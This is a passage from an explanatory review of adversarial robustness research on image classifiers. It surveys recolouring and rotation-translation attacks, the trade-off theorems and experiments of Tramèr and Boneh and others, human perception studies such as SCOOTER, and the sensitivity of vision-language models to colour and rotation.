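The evidence on fog and contrast is less direct. The large losses in OODRobustBench fit the explanation, but they include the effect of an attack, which may be stronger on pale pictures simply because its budget stays the same. Zhang and Zhu tested pictures at saturation level 1 without an attack, and the adversarially trained network still lost more accuracy than the ordinary one. Kihara's group found a similar trade-off in a network trained on event-camera data. It was less sensitive than the ordinary network to very fine noise but was vulnerable to changes in contrast.

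This explanation doesn't account for the hue results. The noise-trained network also became less sensitive to fine noise, yet it did slightly better than the ordinary network when the hue was rotated. A network can therefore become less dependent on fine detail without becoming more sensitive to colour. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fine texture and so may push a network to rely more on the colour cues that remain. They also point out that a hue rotation changes all the colours in a picture together, which is very different from the small pixel changes used in adversarial training.

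## Can recolouring alone defeat a robust model, and do people still see the same object?

Recolouring can defeat an adversarially trained model if the attacker can choose almost any colours. In 2018, an attack that changed only hue and saturation cut the accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group from 87.3% to 8.4%. Attacks that limit how far each colour can move do much less damage alone, but they make small pixel changes considerably more effective when the two are combined. It is harder to tell whether people still see the same object, because studies of these attacks have not asked people what the pictures show. Some asked whether the pictures look real, and others did not ask people anything.

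### Two numbers for each picture

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel. Saturation here means colourfulness, as in a photo editor, and not the push towards black and white that Ding and colleagues used. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue values. The attacker shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount, does the same with saturation, and leaves value alone:

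$$x_H^{*}=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^{*}=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^{*}=x_V$$

All three quantities run from 0 to 1. Hue wraps round because the colour wheel is a circle, while "clip" keeps saturation within that range.

For example, a red pixel (200, 40, 40) becomes the green pixel (40, 200, 40) if its hue moves a third of the way round the colour wheel. Its value is still 200, but its red and green channels have each changed by 160, which is 20 times the usual budget of 8.

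The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts on each picture and stops at the first pair that makes the model err. The hue shift can take any value from the start. The saturation shift is zero on the first trial, and its range then widens steadily to almost the full scale, so the search favours pictures that keep roughly their original colourfulness.

The recolouring attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network, VGG16, from 93.6% to 5.7%. It reduced the robust model's accuracy to 8.4%, compared with 45.8% under PGD, the attack used in that model's training. Recolouring was far more damaging to the robust model than PGD, even though it uses no gradients and adjusts only two numbers.

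Much of the attack's strength comes from choosing a different colour shift for each picture. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of the pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to make VGG16 give specific wrong answers, and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts. On average, the attacker could get a picture labelled as about three of the nine wrong classes.

The published accuracies include attacks that succeeded late in the search, when the saturation shift could be large enough to drain a picture of colour or make it garish. Hosseini and Poovendran do not report how many successful attacks needed such large shifts.

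### One colour function for the whole picture

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, objected that this kind of recolouring produces green skies and purple grass. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies a single function to every pixel, so pixels that share a colour in the original still match afterwards. They reasoned that people would tolerate a larger change if it was uniform, because uniform changes preserve outlines and shading.

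The attacker controls f through a three-dimensional grid of colours, and interpolates for colours that fall between grid points. The main version of the attack uses CIELUV, a colour system that separates lightness from colour and places colours so that equal distances look roughly equally different. The attacker looks for the function that minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\lVert (f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\rVert_2$$

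The first term is low when the classifier errs. The second adds up the differences between the shift at each grid colour gⱼ and the shifts at its neighbours N(j), so it discourages the attacker from shifting similar colours differently, such as making green lighter and yellow-green darker. Each colour can also move at most 0.06 along each axis of CIELUV, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or 0.1 per channel in the RGB version, which is about 25 steps out of 255.

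The smoothness term is a penalty, so the attacker can accept some roughness if it makes the model misclassify the picture. This matters for small pictures such as those in CIFAR-10, which have only 1,024 pixels. The CIELUV grid has 16,384 points, so a rough enough function could recolour many of those pixels almost individually.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the attack alone and in combination with two others. One was a pixel attack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the other was StAdv, which warps the picture slightly. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

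| Model | No attack | Colour | Pixel attack | Colour and pixel | Colour, pixel and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against the pixel attack | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training against pixel changes helps against recolouring. Recolouring alone cuts the undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, but the TRADES model still classifies 59.2% of the pictures correctly. Under the RGB version of the attack, its accuracy is 81.3%, only three points below its clean accuracy, even though each channel can change by three times as much as in training. This agrees with OODRobustBench, which found that robustness to pixel attacks predicts robustness to mild recolouring fairly well.

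These accuracies are upper limits, as with any attack. Extending the search from 100 to 300 steps lowered the TRADES model's accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2% under recolouring alone, and from 29.0% to 22.0% under recolouring combined with the pixel attack. An even longer search might lower them further.

### Why an ℓ∞ budget does not cover recolouring

An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel value can change separately, so it must be small enough that independent noise doesn't spoil the picture. A recolouring shifts many pixel values together, and a person can still make out the object after changes many times larger than that budget.

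A larger budget is a poor solution. A budget of 0.1 would cover every change that the RGB version of ReColorAdv can make, but it would also allow noise of up to 25 steps in every channel of every pixel. Covering the hue attack would take a budget close to the whole pixel scale, which would let the attacker replace one picture with another.

Combining the two kinds of change also produces pictures that neither could produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for a grey picture that an attacker can darken or lighten uniformly. Suppose the attacker can darken the picture by up to 10% and has a pixel budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Darkening by 10% takes pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.45 and 0.72. The second pixel has moved by 0.08, more than twice the pixel budget, so pixel changes alone could not produce this picture. If the attacker then raises the first pixel by 0.03, to 0.48, uniform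 darkening alone could not produce the result either, because the first pixel has lost 4% of its value and the second 10%. With these limits, the proof works for any picture with a pixel brighter than about 0.31.

The results for the TRADES model show that such combinations matter in practice. Colour alone cost it 25.2 points of accuracy, and the pixel attack alone cost it 30.8. An attacker who could use either one on each picture, but never both, could therefore not have pushed accuracy below 28.4%. The combined attack pushed it to 22.0%, so at least six pictures in every hundred withstood each attack separately but not the mixture. (Some of those six may have been vulnerable to a single attack that the search failed to find.)

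A claim of robustness at 8/255 therefore doesn't cover a photograph that someone has first recoloured slightly and then attacked within the same 8/255.

### Steering a colourisation network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv, an attack that produces natural-looking colours in a different way, using a neural network that other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the grey picture, small patches of colour called hints, and a mask that marks where the hints belong.

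The attacker keeps the lightness of the original photograph, discards its colours and has a colourisation network recolour it. The attacker then uses gradients to adjust the hints and mask given to the network, without changing its weights, so that the recoloured picture receives a chosen wrong label. In a separate version, Bhattad and colleagues changed the network's weights instead and gave it no hints. The colours became unrealistic and often resembled those of the target class. For instance, a grey road turned blue when the aim was to have a car classified as a tench, a kind of fish.

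The attack protects colours that are hard to vary plausibly, but no norm limits the change. It divides the picture into eight groups of similar colours, measures how certain the colourisation network is about each group, and takes 50 hints from the original colours of the most certain groups, usually the top four. A road therefore tends to stay grey, while an umbrella can become almost any colour. With these settings, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.448, or about 114 steps out of 255, compared with the usual ImageNet budget of 4 steps.

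The attack succeeded on more than 99% of pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50. Bhattad and colleagues then took the pictures that had fooled it and tested them on two larger networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, but they didn't attack a robust model directly. Depending on the settings, the recoloured pictures fooled the robust network 10% to 19% of the time and the ordinary one 7% to 17% of the time. Pictures from two pixel attacks fooled each network less than 1.5% of the time.

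So adversarial training gave no visible protection against these transferred recolourings. But the success rates are low for both networks, and the test does not show what would happen if the attacker had access to the robust network.

### Tests from 2025

In 2025, as part of SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues tested directly whether recolouring alone can defeat a robust model. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, chosen because RobustBench ranked it as the most robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used the hue-saturation attack, cAdv and the newer Natural Color Fool, which divides a photograph into regions and gives each one colours typical of such regions in a large photo collection.

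The hue-saturation attack fooled the network on 14.2% of the photographs, cAdv on 30.8% and Natural Color Fool on 92.2%, so at least one colour attack can defeat a robust ImageNet model almost completely without any pixel noise.

The 14.2% result for hue and saturation is strikingly low, given that the same attack with the same 1,000 trials overturned about 90% of the robust CIFAR-10 model's correct answers. One likely reason is that Fazlija and colleagues selected, for each class, the photographs that the network classified correctly with the most confidence, which should be the hardest to attack. Kihara's adversarially trained ImageNet network lost about a quarter of its correct answers to hue rotation with no attacker, which also suggests that 14.2% understates the danger for ordinary photographs. The networks and their training differ too, so the choice of photographs may not be the whole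 explanation.

All three attacks worked directly on the target network. An attacker without access to it would have to prepare the images on another network and hope they also fool the target. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that colour attacks produce more natural-looking images but often transfer poorly to other networks.

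Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are also sensitive to colour. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) made nine recoloured versions of each of 493 pictures for *ColorBench* by rotating the hue of the whole picture, the object the question asked about, or the largest unrelated region. The correct answers did not depend on colour, and human experts removed unnatural or barely visible edits.

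A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original image and all nine recoloured versions. This amounts to an attacker trying all nine recolourings. One model with half a billion parameters scored 38.7%, and one with 26 billion scored 83.0%. These scores do not isolate the effect of colour, because a model that fails on the original also loses the point. Liang and colleagues don't describe any of the models as adversarially trained, so the results are little evidence of whether such training would help.

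### Keeping the label and looking unmodified

A recoloured picture can keep its label and still look altered, so the formal definition in SCOOTER treats the two as separate conditions. It starts from a picture x that has one correct label and that the model f classifies correctly. An altered picture x′ is an "unrestricted adversarial example" if a pixel norm does not define the alteration and three conditions hold:

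$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{1. Same label:} && h(x')=h(x)\\
&\text{2. Model error:} && f(x')\neq h(x')\\
&\text{3. Unnoticed:} && |r'-r|\le\Delta
\end{aligned}$$

Here h(x) is the label people most often give picture x, r and r′ are the average human ratings of how real the original and altered pictures look, and Δ is the largest difference between r and r′ that still counts as unnoticeable.

A model could easily misclassify a photograph of a cat recoloured purple, even though people would still call it a cat. Everyone would notice the recolouring, but this would still be an error under a semantic-preserving shift, because the shift only has to leave people seeing the same object.

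### What 346 people noticed

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition on the three colour attacks and on three attacks that use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They recruited participants online and excluded those who failed tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention. The remaining 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

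| Attack | Robust model fooled (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

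They set Δ at 0.2 and used an equivalence test, which assumes that the two averages differ by more than Δ and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The data were not strong enough for any of the six attacks. An equivalence test can fail because there were too few raters, but there is little doubt here that the averages differ by more than Δ, since even the smallest gap is more than five times that size.

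The most successful attack on the model was also the most obvious to people, and the least successful was the hardest to spot. This is weak evidence of a general trade-off, because there were only six attacks and the four in between do not consistently follow this pattern.

Bhattad and colleagues had found cAdv pictures much more convincing. Workers saw an original and an attacked picture side by side for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They picked the cAdv version 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. But the measure is noisy, since for photocopiers people picked the attacked picture only 27% of the time even when a pixel attack had barely altered it.

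The two studies also used different pictures. Bhattad's team needed to fool only an ordinary network, while Fazlija's attacks had to fool a robust one, which may require cruder changes. If this explains the difference, adversarial training also makes attacks easier for people to notice, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Nobody has tested this by showing the same raters cAdv pictures made against both kinds of network.

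The conditions in SCOOTER also made edits easier to detect. Participants had practised spotting edits, knew that they were looking for them, and spent about six seconds or more on a typical picture. They were told to count greyscale pictures and social-media filters as modified. Someone scrolling past a tinted photograph might well notice the tint but see nothing unusual in it.

The results are still strong evidence against calling these six attacks imperceptible, and against relying on software to judge whether they are. A standard automatic measure of how closely a set of pictures resembles real photographs ranked Natural Color Fool best of the six, but people rated it the most obviously modified. Laidlaw and Feizi used another automatic measure, LPIPS, to support their claim that ReColorAdv is hard to see. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automatic measures, including LPIPS, with human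 ratings of individual pictures, and none tracked those ratings reliably across the attacks. SCOOTER did not include ReColorAdv, whose changes may be less noticeable because its limits are much tighter.

A visible attack is also easier to screen for. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rated between 89% and 95% of the pictures from the three colour attacks as modified, and 96% of the real photographs as real. This test did not cover an attacker who knows about such a screen and tries to fool it as well.

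### Do people still name the same object?

None of this tests whether people still see the same object. SCOOTER's participants judged whether a picture was modified, and Bhattad's workers judged which of two pictures looked real, but neither group named the object. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on "shape bias", the finding that people who learn a name for a new object extend it to other objects mainly by shape. That is a reasonable argument that people would still recognise a green car as a car, but it comes from research on how people learn words, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

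Keeping value fixed also doesn't guarantee that the shape stays visible. Pure blue and pure yellow have the same value, but yellow looks far lighter. A blue bird stands out against a white wall, but shifting its hue halfway around the colour wheel would turn it yellow and make it nearly disappear.

The best indirect evidence comes from other classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled the robust ResNet-50 and showed them to ordinary networks. If the recolouring had destroyed whatever identifies the object, these networks should have failed too. These are the accuracies of two of them, in per cent:

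| Pictures | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Hue-saturation | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| cAdv | 74.5 | 88.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 65.6 | 91.6 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 26.6 | 34.8 |

For all three colour attacks, the vision transformer still gives the original label to at least 88% of the pictures. Enough information to identify the object therefore survives in most of them, and people probably recognise it too. (This doesn't prove that the robust network is more sensitive to colour than the ordinary ones, since the attacks chose colours to fool that particular network.)

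The case that people still see the same object is much weaker for the diffusion attack ACA, which generates new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. When both networks misclassify most of these pictures, either the attack transfers well between networks or the object has changed.

Fine-grained classes are a problem even for colour attacks. One photograph in SCOOTER belongs to the ImageNet class "green lizard", and Natural Color Fool turned it a conspicuous red. Anyone would still call it a lizard, but it is much less clear whether they would choose "green lizard" from a list of similar species, and the model's answer is judged against that label.

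CIFAR-10's ten classes are broad enough that recolouring should rarely change which one a person sees. In the main result from 2018, the hue-saturation attack turned the robust model's correct answers into wrong ones on 78.9% of the test pictures. Even if people no longer recognised the object in a quarter of those, the model would still be wrong about a recognisable object in 59% of the test set.

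## Do rotations and translations undo adversarial training?

Rotation and translation move an image's edges, which recolouring leaves in place. Adversarial training gives almost no protection against an attacker who can rotate and shift images. On CIFAR-10, rotating each image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels cuts an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 80.2% to 6.0%. An ordinary network's accuracy falls to 2.8%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network does far worse than the ordinary one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%.

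These results come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). Mądry was one of the researchers, and the adversarially trained networks were similar to those his group had built to withstand pixel attacks.

### Thirty degrees and three pixels

The attacker chooses an angle θ and two offsets, δu and δv. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

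$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

Rotating an MNIST digit by 30 degrees moves a point at the edge of the image by about seven pixels and leaves the centre in place. Engstrom et al. limited translations to roughly a tenth of the image's width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They filled the empty corners with black.

They compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. The simplest picks one combination at random, and a stronger version picks ten and keeps the most damaging. Gradient search takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does, but adjusts the angle and offsets instead of the pixels. Grid search tries 31 angles with five offsets in each direction, 775 combinations in all. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

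| Dataset and training | No attack | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.2 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

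The table has no adversarially trained ImageNet network because Engstrom's group did not test one.

On MNIST, the extra damage to the adversarially trained network comes from translation. Both networks keep about 71% accuracy when the attacker can only rotate the digits. If the attacker can only translate them, the ordinary network keeps 89.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 34.1%.

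Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so the researchers checked whether missing content explained the errors. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view and trained new ordinary networks on the padded images. A grid search over rotations and shifts still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The altered pictures also remain recognisable, at least to a network that has seen such pictures before. Networks trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture reached an accuracy under grid search of 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. So for nearly every MNIST digit, a network can still work out the correct label after any of the 775 changes.

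### Why gradients fail here

PGD works well on pixels because, as Mądry's group found, different runs end at similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and offset, and found many low peaks. A gradient search stops at the nearest one, even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search no direction. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range, so a picture might fool it at 8 and 15 degrees but not at 11.

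Having only three numbers to adjust probably makes this worse, since a search that gets stuck has few other directions to try. But it also makes exhaustive search practical. The grid of rotations and shifts contains 775 pictures, while a grid with just two options for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture would contain 2^3072.

The grid is coarse, with steps of two degrees and, on the small pictures, one and a half pixels. A network could fail between these steps, so the accuracies are still only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. Only a certificate covering all the intermediate angles could rule out such failures.

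The choice of search method can reverse a comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training appears to lower accuracy by 29 points under gradient search, but the adversarially trained network is three points ahead under grid search. On MNIST, the two networks look equally robust under gradient search despite a 25-point gap.

### Rotating first, then changing the pixels

Engstrom and colleagues found that when an attacker rotates a picture and then adds a small pixel change, the damage from the two attacks roughly adds up. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) measured the combined effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES against pixel attacks only. The network's accuracy was 84.9% on clean pictures and 56.6% under PGD, a pixel attack. A grid search over rotations and shifts cut accuracy to 18.5%,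 and applying PGD to the rotated pictures cut it to 4.5%.

The network lost nearly all the robustness it had gained from adversarial training when the attacker could rotate the picture before perturbing its pixels, even though the pixel budget was the same.

### One strong clue and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether any classifier could withstand both kinds of attack. They proved that, in one simple task, no classifier can do much better than guessing when its error rates under the two attacks are averaged. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

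$$x_0\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(y,\tfrac{1}{\alpha^{2}}\right),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Tramèr and Boneh work through an example with α = 2 and 200 weak features. The strong feature averages +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single weak feature is almost useless. Together, the weak features are as informative as the strong feature, and either source gives the right label about 98% of the time.

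The pixel attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.28, which is enough to move the average of every weak feature from +0.14 to −0.14, so they all point to the wrong class. The attack barely affects the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only that feature is still right about 92% of the time.

The rotation attacker can swap the strong feature with a nearby weak one but cannot change any values. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong feature can end up in any of 49 positions. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other 152 features, which gives an error of about 4%. But that classifier relies entirely on weak features, which the pixel attacker can reverse.

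Even a cleverer classifier can't reliably resist both attacks. When the pixel attacker reverses the weak features of a picture labelled +1, the strong position still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. In a picture labelled −1, the weak features already point to −1, and they vary so much that one of the 48 nearby values is very likely to look like a strong +1. The rotation attacker swaps that value into the strong position, and the real strong value goes unnoticed among the others. The two pictures now look almost alike but have opposite labels, so a classifier that gets one right will usually get the other wrong.

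If R∞ is the error rate under the pixel attack, R_RT the error rate under rotation and translation, and N the number of positions, the theorem states that

$$\frac{R_\infty+R_{RT}}{2}\ \ge\ \frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

The last term shrinks as N grows. For 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier with 8% error under the pixel attack would therefore have at least 77% error under rotation.

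The theorem covers every classifier, regardless of its size or training, but it assumes that the data's weak features are independent and interchangeable, so the features around the strong one can't help identify it once it has moved. Rotating a real image moves neighbouring pixels together. A cat's ear stays attached to its head, for example, and a network can learn to look for that arrangement anywhere in the picture. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

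Still, the theorem suggests a reason for the MNIST result. The digits are centered, so adversarial training may lead a network to depend on strong clues in fixed places, which a three-pixel shift would disrupt.

### Larger rotations and larger pixel budgets

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, looked for the same conflict in real images. They trained one series of networks with random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, up to 180 degrees either way, and another with PGD, allowing increasingly large pixel changes. They then measured each network's robustness to both rotations and pixel changes, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The test rotations were random, which makes them much milder than the ones an attacker would choose.

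In the charts, training with wider rotations made predictions more stable under rotation and less stable under pixel attacks, including in networks whose design builds in rotation by multiples of 90 degrees. Training with larger pixel-attack budgets had the opposite effect.

These charts count how often a prediction stays the same, whether or not it is right. On MNIST this penalises a network for correctly reading an upside-down 6 as a 9. The measure also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a failure. In their *Supplementary Material*, Kamath and colleagues show the same trends in accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 networks, including VGG16. But their table of VGG16's accuracies under PGD at 8/255 and under random rotations of up to 180 degrees is less clear-cut. All figures are in per cent:

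| Training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary, with rotated pictures | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial, with rotated pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotated pictures first, then adversarial | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Adversarial first, then rotated pictures | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
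| Rotated pictures first, then both, gradually harder | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one point, even though it lowers clean accuracy by almost 13. An ordinary network has no robustness to adversarial perturbations of 8/255, so the charts show rotation training reducing its robustness only at smaller perturbation budgets.

Adding rotated pictures to adversarial training lowers accuracy under the pixel attack by 12 points, which is the better evidence of a conflict. But clean accuracy also falls by 25 points, and the share of correct answers that survive the attack rises slightly, from 56% to 60%. The drop seems to come from the network having trouble learning the harder task rather than from it becoming easier to attack.

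Training in two stages did not help, because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. Kamath and colleagues did better by gradually raising the range of rotations and the pixel budget together during training. Their best version was nine points more accurate on rotated images than plain adversarial training with rotations, and four points more accurate under the pixel attack.

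They also prove a trade-off in a variant of the simple task, but it is weaker than it sounds. If accuracy under the pixel attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy on rotated data is at most ηp/(1 − p), where p is how often the strong feature agrees with the label. Rotation does not move the strong feature in this variant. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate under both the pixel attack and rotation, which the bound allows. The two kinds of robustness are incompatible only when p is close to one half, where the strong feature barely helps predict the label.

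### Choosing a balance

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, treat the problem as a choice among trade-offs. A network is Pareto optimal if no change could improve one kind of performance without harming another. Their training method combines four losses: one each for clean pictures, pixel attacks, local warping, and attacks that rotate, shift or stretch the whole picture. It recalculates the weights of these losses at every step, and a setting called r controls the required level of robustness.

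These are their CIFAR-10 results after training with a strong pixel attack, with a budget of 16/255. Apart from clean accuracy, each figure is an average over several attack strengths, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel attack | Warping | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Equal weights for all attacks | 56.4 | 64.1 | 82.5 | 51.4 |
| Pareto, r = 3.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
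| Pareto, r = 3.7 | 79.7 | 58.7 | 77.6 | 67.6 |
| Pareto, r = 4.2 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 52.0 |

Raising r from 3.5 to 3.7 improved robustness to both pixel attacks and rotation. Raising it further to 4.2 gained another 6.5 points against pixel attacks but lost more than 15 against rotation. The main benefit of r = 3.7 over equal weights was 23 points higher accuracy on clean images. When training used a milder pixel attack, the new method was less than two points better than equal weights on each kind of attack.

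Sun and colleagues also report that PGD training alone cut the rotation score from 57.3% to 18.9%, and they call the trade-off "fundamental". However, their rotation attack uses gradients, and Engstrom's gradient search produced a similar drop on CIFAR-10 that disappeared under grid search. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from gradient searches missing the rotations that fool ordinary networks.

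Warping follows a different pattern. Sun and colleagues found that PGD training raised the warping score from 9.3% to 72.3%, whereas OODRobustBench found almost no correlation between robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to warping. These findings are compatible because Sun and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with an ordinary one, while nearly all the models in OODRobustBench were adversarially trained.

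### A law, or a product of training?

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is the main reason to suspect a law. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) add an argument about network design in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. If a linear classifier's answer stays the same when a picture slides sideways and re-enters on the other side, the classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the picture's average brightness.

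Suppose a shift-invariant linear classifier, which can use only average brightness, has to tell a white dot from a black dot on a mid-grey picture of 1,024 pixels. Changing every pixel by about an eighth of a step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale cancels the difference in average brightness. A classifier that used only the dot's pixel would withstand changes of up to 127 steps. Real networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues show that some very wide ones behave like the shift-invariant linear classifier in simple cases.

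However, experiments suggest that a network can learn to resist both attacks with a modest loss of accuracy on each. Rowe and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever attack was more damaging to each image. It reached 54.8% accuracy under PGD and 77.4% under rotation and translation, compared with 56.6% and 82.0% for networks trained only on the attack being tested. Training on both therefore lowered accuracy by about two and five points, whereas leaving rotation out of training lowered accuracy under rotation and translation by more than 60. In a similar experiment on MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found losses of about two and nine points.

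They also point out that a crude rule could avoid the conflict on CIFAR-10 if attackers never combine the two methods. Rotated pictures have black corners, so a program could send them to a network trained on rotations and all other pictures to one trained on pixel attacks. Their jointly trained network did not do as well as this, which may reflect a limit of the training.

Mixed attacks are harder to withstand. The network that Rowe's group trained on both attacks was 53.7% accurate when the attacker could use either one alone, but 20.4% accurate when the attacker could rotate a picture and then apply PGD. Including such mixtures in training raised accuracy against them to 40.2%. Rowe and colleagues prove that, in a version of the simple task, no linear classifier can beat guessing against a mixed attack, but they note that deeper networks may be able to.

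For photographs, most of the weakness to rotation seems to come from training without rotated images. The remaining gap of a few points could reflect a real conflict, too little data or imperfect training, and these experiments cannot separate the three. No theorem shows that the conflict is unavoidable for real images.

### Rotation and current models

Rotation still changes the answers of much newer models. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3 families on multiple-choice questions about pictures. For the smallest Qwen model, with two billion parameters, rotation changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 7.9% for rescaling, 6.5% for cropping or padding, and 6.2% for translation. Only writing a suggested answer across the picture changed more, at 19.2%.

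Rotation changed at least one answer for about 17% of pictures, the same share as translation, even though Wani and colleagues tried only two rotations per picture and eight translations. Of 6,986 rotated trials, 390 went from right to wrong and 262 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Larger models were more accurate overall but no more stable.

Ordinary large-scale training has not removed these models' sensitivity to rotation. None of them was adversarially trained, so the results are not evidence about how adversarial training would affect that sensitivity.

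The image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, may be part of the cause. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the numbers that several encoders produce for a picture and its rotated copy. The numbers stay similar up to about 30 degrees and differ more at larger angles, with the difference growing fastest in an encoder called DINOv2. Every vision-language model in the study also had trouble recognising rotation in pictures of written characters, though closed models did better than open ones. Recognising rotation is a separate skill from naming what a picture shows, since a network that ignored rotation completely would read every tilted letter correctly but couldn't tell that it was tilted.

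## What does a robustness certificate still promise when the images change?

The accuracies under rotation and recolouring in the last two sections are upper limits, because a better search might fool the networks more often. A certificate removes that uncertainty, but only for the changes it covers. The usual certificate covers a small region around one picture, and mild brightening takes the picture well outside it. Researchers have since built certificates for brightness, rotation and hue. Some cover very large changes, though the certified networks are usually less accurate.

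Adversarial training produces no certificate. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, point out that an adversarially trained network may still fail against unknown or stronger attacks. A certificate requires a proof that covers every allowed change, including changes no one has tried in an attack.

### Two ways to prove that an answer is stable

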